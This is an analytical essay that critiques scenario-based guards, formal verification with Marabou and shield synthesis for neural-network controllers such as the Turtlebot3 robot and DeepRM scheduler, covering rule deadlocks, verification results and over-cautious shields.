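The argument for a guard is that the event selection mechanism triggers only events that no scenario blocks, so the system cannot take an action that a rule blocks, whatever scores the network produces. This holds even if nobody understands how the network works.

However, the mechanism enforces only the block, which makes the system safe only if the rule forbids the right actions, some safe action remains, and the sensor readings are true. In Katz's design, the rules wait for the same input event as the network, so they don't check the sensors. If the Turtlebot3's laser passes through a glass door, the measured distance is too long, the rule against driving forward near obstacles blocks nothing, and the network receives the same wrong distance.

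A rule can also be right about each step on its own and still allow a crash. Katz does not discuss this problem, so the example here is invented. A cart drives toward a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves as many meters as its new speed. The rule blocks any speed that would bring the cart to the wall in that step.

| Step | Distance to wall | Current speed | Speeds the rule allows | Network's choice |
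| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2, 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | none | deadlock |

At step 3 the cart can slow down only to 2, which is still too fast, so the program stops while the cart keeps moving. The mistake came at step 2, when slowing to 2 would have let the cart stop a meter short of the wall. A cart that has just moved at speed v needs another (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 meters to stop, so a better rule blocks any speed that leaves that distance or less to the wall. Writing this rule requires knowing how the cart brakes.

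This is less of a problem for some of the systems that Katz and his colleagues studied, because DeepRM can always pass and the Turtlebot3 can turn on the spot.

### When rules conflict

Even if each rule is right, two of them together can leave no action. Katz shows this on his toy network with the outputs y₁ and y₂. One rule forces y₂ whenever x₁ > 0 and x₂ < x₁, by blocking y₁. Another developer, worried that the network might always choose y₂, adds a rule that blocks y₂ once after it has occurred three times in a row. Now the input (2, 1) keeps arriving:

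| Input number | Blocked by the first rule | Blocked by the second rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | y₁ | nothing | y₂ |
| 2 | y₁ | nothing | y₂ |
| 3 | y₁ | nothing | y₂ |
| 4 | y₁ | y₂ | deadlock |

(Katz writes that three such inputs are enough, but in his diagram the second rule blocks y₂ only on the input after the third.)

A model checker can find this before anyone runs the system. It follows every event that could occur in each combined state until it reaches a state where no event is enabled. In this example there are at most 32 combined states, because the first rule has two states, the second has eight and the network scenario has two. The inputs are real numbers, but the checker can sort them into those that meet the first rule's condition and those that don't.

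When the checker reaches the deadlock, it returns the events that led there as a counterexample: the input (2, 1) followed by y₂, three times, and then (2, 1) again. The developer can see from this which rules conflict and change one of them, for example by letting the second rule apply only when the first does not. The developer then has to run the check again, in case the change caused a new conflict.

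The check assumes that the network might pick any output that no rule blocks, and it never runs the network itself. If it finds no deadlock, no network can cause one under those rules. The check can raise false alarms, because some of the deadlocks it finds may depend on choices that the actual network never makes. Katz suggests running the check after each new rule, but he reports no such run on DeepRM or Custard.

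The Turtlebot3 rules could conflict in the same way if they all ran as a guard. Once the robot has turned left by 180 degrees, one rule blocks further left turns and another blocks right turns until the robot moves forward. If an obstacle is in front of the robot, the lidar rule blocks moving forward too.

### Proofs about networks trained with scenarios

Training with scenarios does not guarantee that a network will obey a rule, because a penalty discourages a forbidden action but leaves it possible. Corsi and colleagues therefore checked compliance separately after training, using Marabou, a verification tool that Katz helped to develop.

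They took 60 robot networks trained in the ordinary way and 60 trained with all three rules. They included only networks that reached their target at least 85 percent of the time. For each network and each rule, they used Marabou to check whether any input would make the network break the rule. Each check was limited to 36 hours and 6 GB of memory.

| Rule | Training | Proved to obey | Found to violate | Timed out |
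| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No turning back and forth | ordinary | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| | with scenarios | 38 | 22 | 0 |
| No turns beyond 180 degrees | ordinary | 0 | 51 | 9 |
| | with scenarios | 41 | 0 | 19 |
| No turning when the way is clear | ordinary | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| | with scenarios | 34 | 9 | 17 |

The 2025 version of the paper moves these results to an appendix and gives the same figures.

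The difference between the two groups is far too large to be chance. The test is stricter than counting violations in a simulator, because a network fails if even one input in the range causes a violation. The violations are therefore weak evidence of how often a network would misbehave in use.

Corsi and colleagues do not report how many networks obeyed all three rules. Anywhere from 0 to 34 of the 60 networks could have proofs for all three. Zero is possible because 67 proofs are missing, enough for every network to lack at least one. At least 22 networks broke a rule, so Yerushalmi's claim of full compliance is wrong if it refers to these networks.

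Two of the rules concern a sequence of decisions, so a query about them must include an assumption about how the lidar readings change as the robot turns. The proof covers only robots that move as assumed.

A larger reservation is that all three rules forbid wasted turns and none addresses collisions. The 2022 paper's introduction says the verification proved that the method "generates safe agents to deploy in *any* environment", which goes well beyond these results. The limitations section more accurately states that the method does not completely guarantee safety.

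Training many networks may not produce even one that Marabou can prove safe from collisions, which is all an engineer needs. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper Katz co-wrote, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained more than 250 agents on Particle World, a simple task of steering to a target in two dimensions, and picked the five best. None collided in 100 random trials, but for each one, verification found inputs on which it would hit a wall. They report that none of the hundreds of networks they analyzed was safe on all inputs.

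In further runs, the five agents collided between 0.21 and 0.62 percent of the time. If those are shares of trials, even the worst agent had a 54 percent chance (0.9938¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 trials without a collision, so a clean record over that many trials is weak evidence of safety.

### Can experts read and write the rules?

Katz describes scenarios as "simple and intuitive". This matters a lot because neither a guard nor a proof helps if the rule is wrong. Corsi and colleagues cite two studies of people learning this style of programming.

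Gordon, Marron and Meerbaum-Salant (2012), in *Spaghetti for the main course?*, take patterns that earlier research had found in children's programs as a sign that scenario-based programming comes naturally. The children had written the programs in Scratch, a programming environment that is not built around scenarios, with no other training and no guidance toward scenarios. But a habit that comes naturally to children does not necessarily produce correct rules.

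The other study is more direct. Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues (2014), in *Scenario-Based Programming*, followed two groups that learned live sequence charts:

- Nine graduate students at the Weizmann Institute built systems both in live sequence charts and in Statecharts, a language that describes the behavior of each object separately. The researchers interviewed all nine.
- Nineteen high-school students majoring in computer science built projects in live sequence charts only. The researchers interviewed four of them.

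The researchers concluded from the interviews, projects and class notes that students working with scenarios thought more abstractly and kept a less detailed picture of the system in mind. They believe this makes programming less demanding. They also note that the method is subjective and the groups were small, which limits how far the findings generalize.

A less detailed picture of the system helps a person write one rule of a guard without studying the others, but that person would miss the deadlock in Katz's example. The study did not count the students' mistakes, and its subjects were trained in computing, not experts in a field such as robotics or networking who had to learn the notation.

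There is also contrary evidence. Experienced programmers are the people most likely to write a guard, but Alexandron, Armoni and colleagues found in *The Effect of Previous Programming Experience on the Learning of Scenario-Based Programming* that such programmers misunderstood the new concepts and sometimes distorted them to keep using familiar patterns.

In 2022 Corsi and colleagues listed the need to know scenario-based programming as a limitation of their method, but the 2025 version omits it. The printed code is a better guide to this limitation than either study. The Aurora rule and two of the robot rules do not match their descriptions, although each rule is short and was written by people who know the notation well. It is unknown whether the code that ran contained these errors, but no one who read the papers before publication caught them.

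### Rules that are too cautious

A guard can also fail by forbidding too much. Corsi and colleagues make this objection to shields, which check each of an agent's actions and replace the unsafe ones. They accept that shields enforce the requirements by construction, but say they depend heavily on prior knowledge and often keep the agent from finding original strategies. They cite a 2022 case study of automated driving by Kamran and colleagues, in which restricting the agent's choices often made it too cautious and could bring the system to a stalemate.

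The objection also applies to Katz's guards, since he notes that override rules are sometimes called shields. His best reply is his point that rules do not make the network unnecessary, because the network still ranks whatever they do not forbid.

That works for DeepRM's rule, which removes only actions that could never have been useful. It is less convincing when there are many rules, because even narrow rules can together leave only the most passive action. For example, a scheduler that is only allowed to pass would avoid deadlock but never run a job.

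One can measure how much a shield interferes with a network's decisions. In Particle World, the shield that Corsi, Amir and colleagues used eliminated collisions while changing only 5 to 11 percent of the agents' actions. But they do not report how often the shielded agents still reached their targets in these runs, which would show whether the shield made them too cautious. They also acknowledge that a shield does not necessarily pick the best of the safe actions.

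### Shields built from a specification

Katz's guards require a person to write each block by hand. For the shields in his later work with Corsi, Guy Amir, Andoni Rodríguez and César Sánchez, a person instead writes a specification (a formula for what must always hold), and a program constructs the shield from it.

The construction treats the task as a game. At each turn the environment chooses an input and the system answers with an output, and the system loses if it ever violates the specification. The program computes the winning region, which contains the states from which the system can go on forever without losing. One way to find it is by elimination:

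W₀ = all states in which the system has not yet lost

Wᵢ₊₁ = the states in Wᵢ where, for every input, some output obeys the specification and leads to a state in Wᵢ

The program repeats the second line until no more states drop out. The shield then allows only outputs that keep the system inside the region. For the cart, the state with 1 meter left at speed 3 drops out in the first round, so the shield would forbid speed 3 at step 2 and make the cart brake. Staying inside the region guarantees a safe reply at every later step, which a hand-written block on the next bad step does not.

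Most earlier methods of this kind handled only statements that are true or false, such as "the robot turned left". In 2019 Wu and colleagues built shields for rules made of linear inequalities. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) extended shields to a wider range of rules about numbers and other data. The method replaces each numerical comparison with a true-or-false variable, adds a formula that records which combinations are possible, and solves the resulting game. While the system runs, a constraint solver converts the true-or-false output back into a number.

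In their example, all values are whole numbers and the specification has two parts. If the input is below 10, the next output must be above 9. If the input is 10 or more, the current output must not exceed it. If the inputs are 5 and then 10, the second output must be above 9 and at most 10, so if the network proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10. When several corrections are possible, the shield can choose the one closest to the network's proposal, which partly answers the charge of over-caution.

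Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues prove that the combined system satisfies the specification whatever network it contains. The proof depends on a shield existing. If the environment can force a violation, the winning region is empty and the construction fails, so the engineer learns about the conflict before the system runs. The team also tested its shields on 13 specifications from Wu and colleagues. The shields took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce an output, compared with 0.56 for the older method.

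Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, a paper without Katz, say that this happens often, and they show how to find out why. One of their specifications is almost the same as the last one. If the input is below 2, the next output must be above 1, and if the input is 2 or more, the current output must be below it. The inputs 1 and 2 now require a whole number above 1 and below 2, and there isn't one. Their method asks a solver for a short series of inputs that defeats every possible reply:

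∃ x₀, …, xₖ₋₁ ∀ y₀, …, yₖ₋₁: the specification fails within k steps

For k = 2, it returns the inputs 1 and 2. This gives the engineer a concrete case to look at, like the model checker's counterexample for a deadlock.

Consulting a shield at every step made the agents' decisions 31 to 40 times slower in Particle World. Corsi, Amir and colleagues therefore used Marabou to find regions of the input space where the network is safe by itself, and switched the shield on only outside them. The shield was then active 29 to 45 percent of the time, and the slowdown fell to between 13 and 22 times. The proofs took about two hours per network, and a retrained network would need new ones. On a robot navigation task, the researchers skipped the proofs to save time and relied on sampling, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

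Even with synthesis, the sensors and the specification still have to be right. Corsi, Amir and colleagues say their approach also assumes access to the dynamics of the environment and somebody who can express the requirements in logic. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which offers tools to make shielding easier, notes that shields are rarely used in reinforcement learning research, although their theory is well studied. Realistic environments contain many details that have nothing to do with safety, and removing them without losing the guarantee takes considerable expertise. DeepRM's rule, by comparison, needs only a list of the empty slots.
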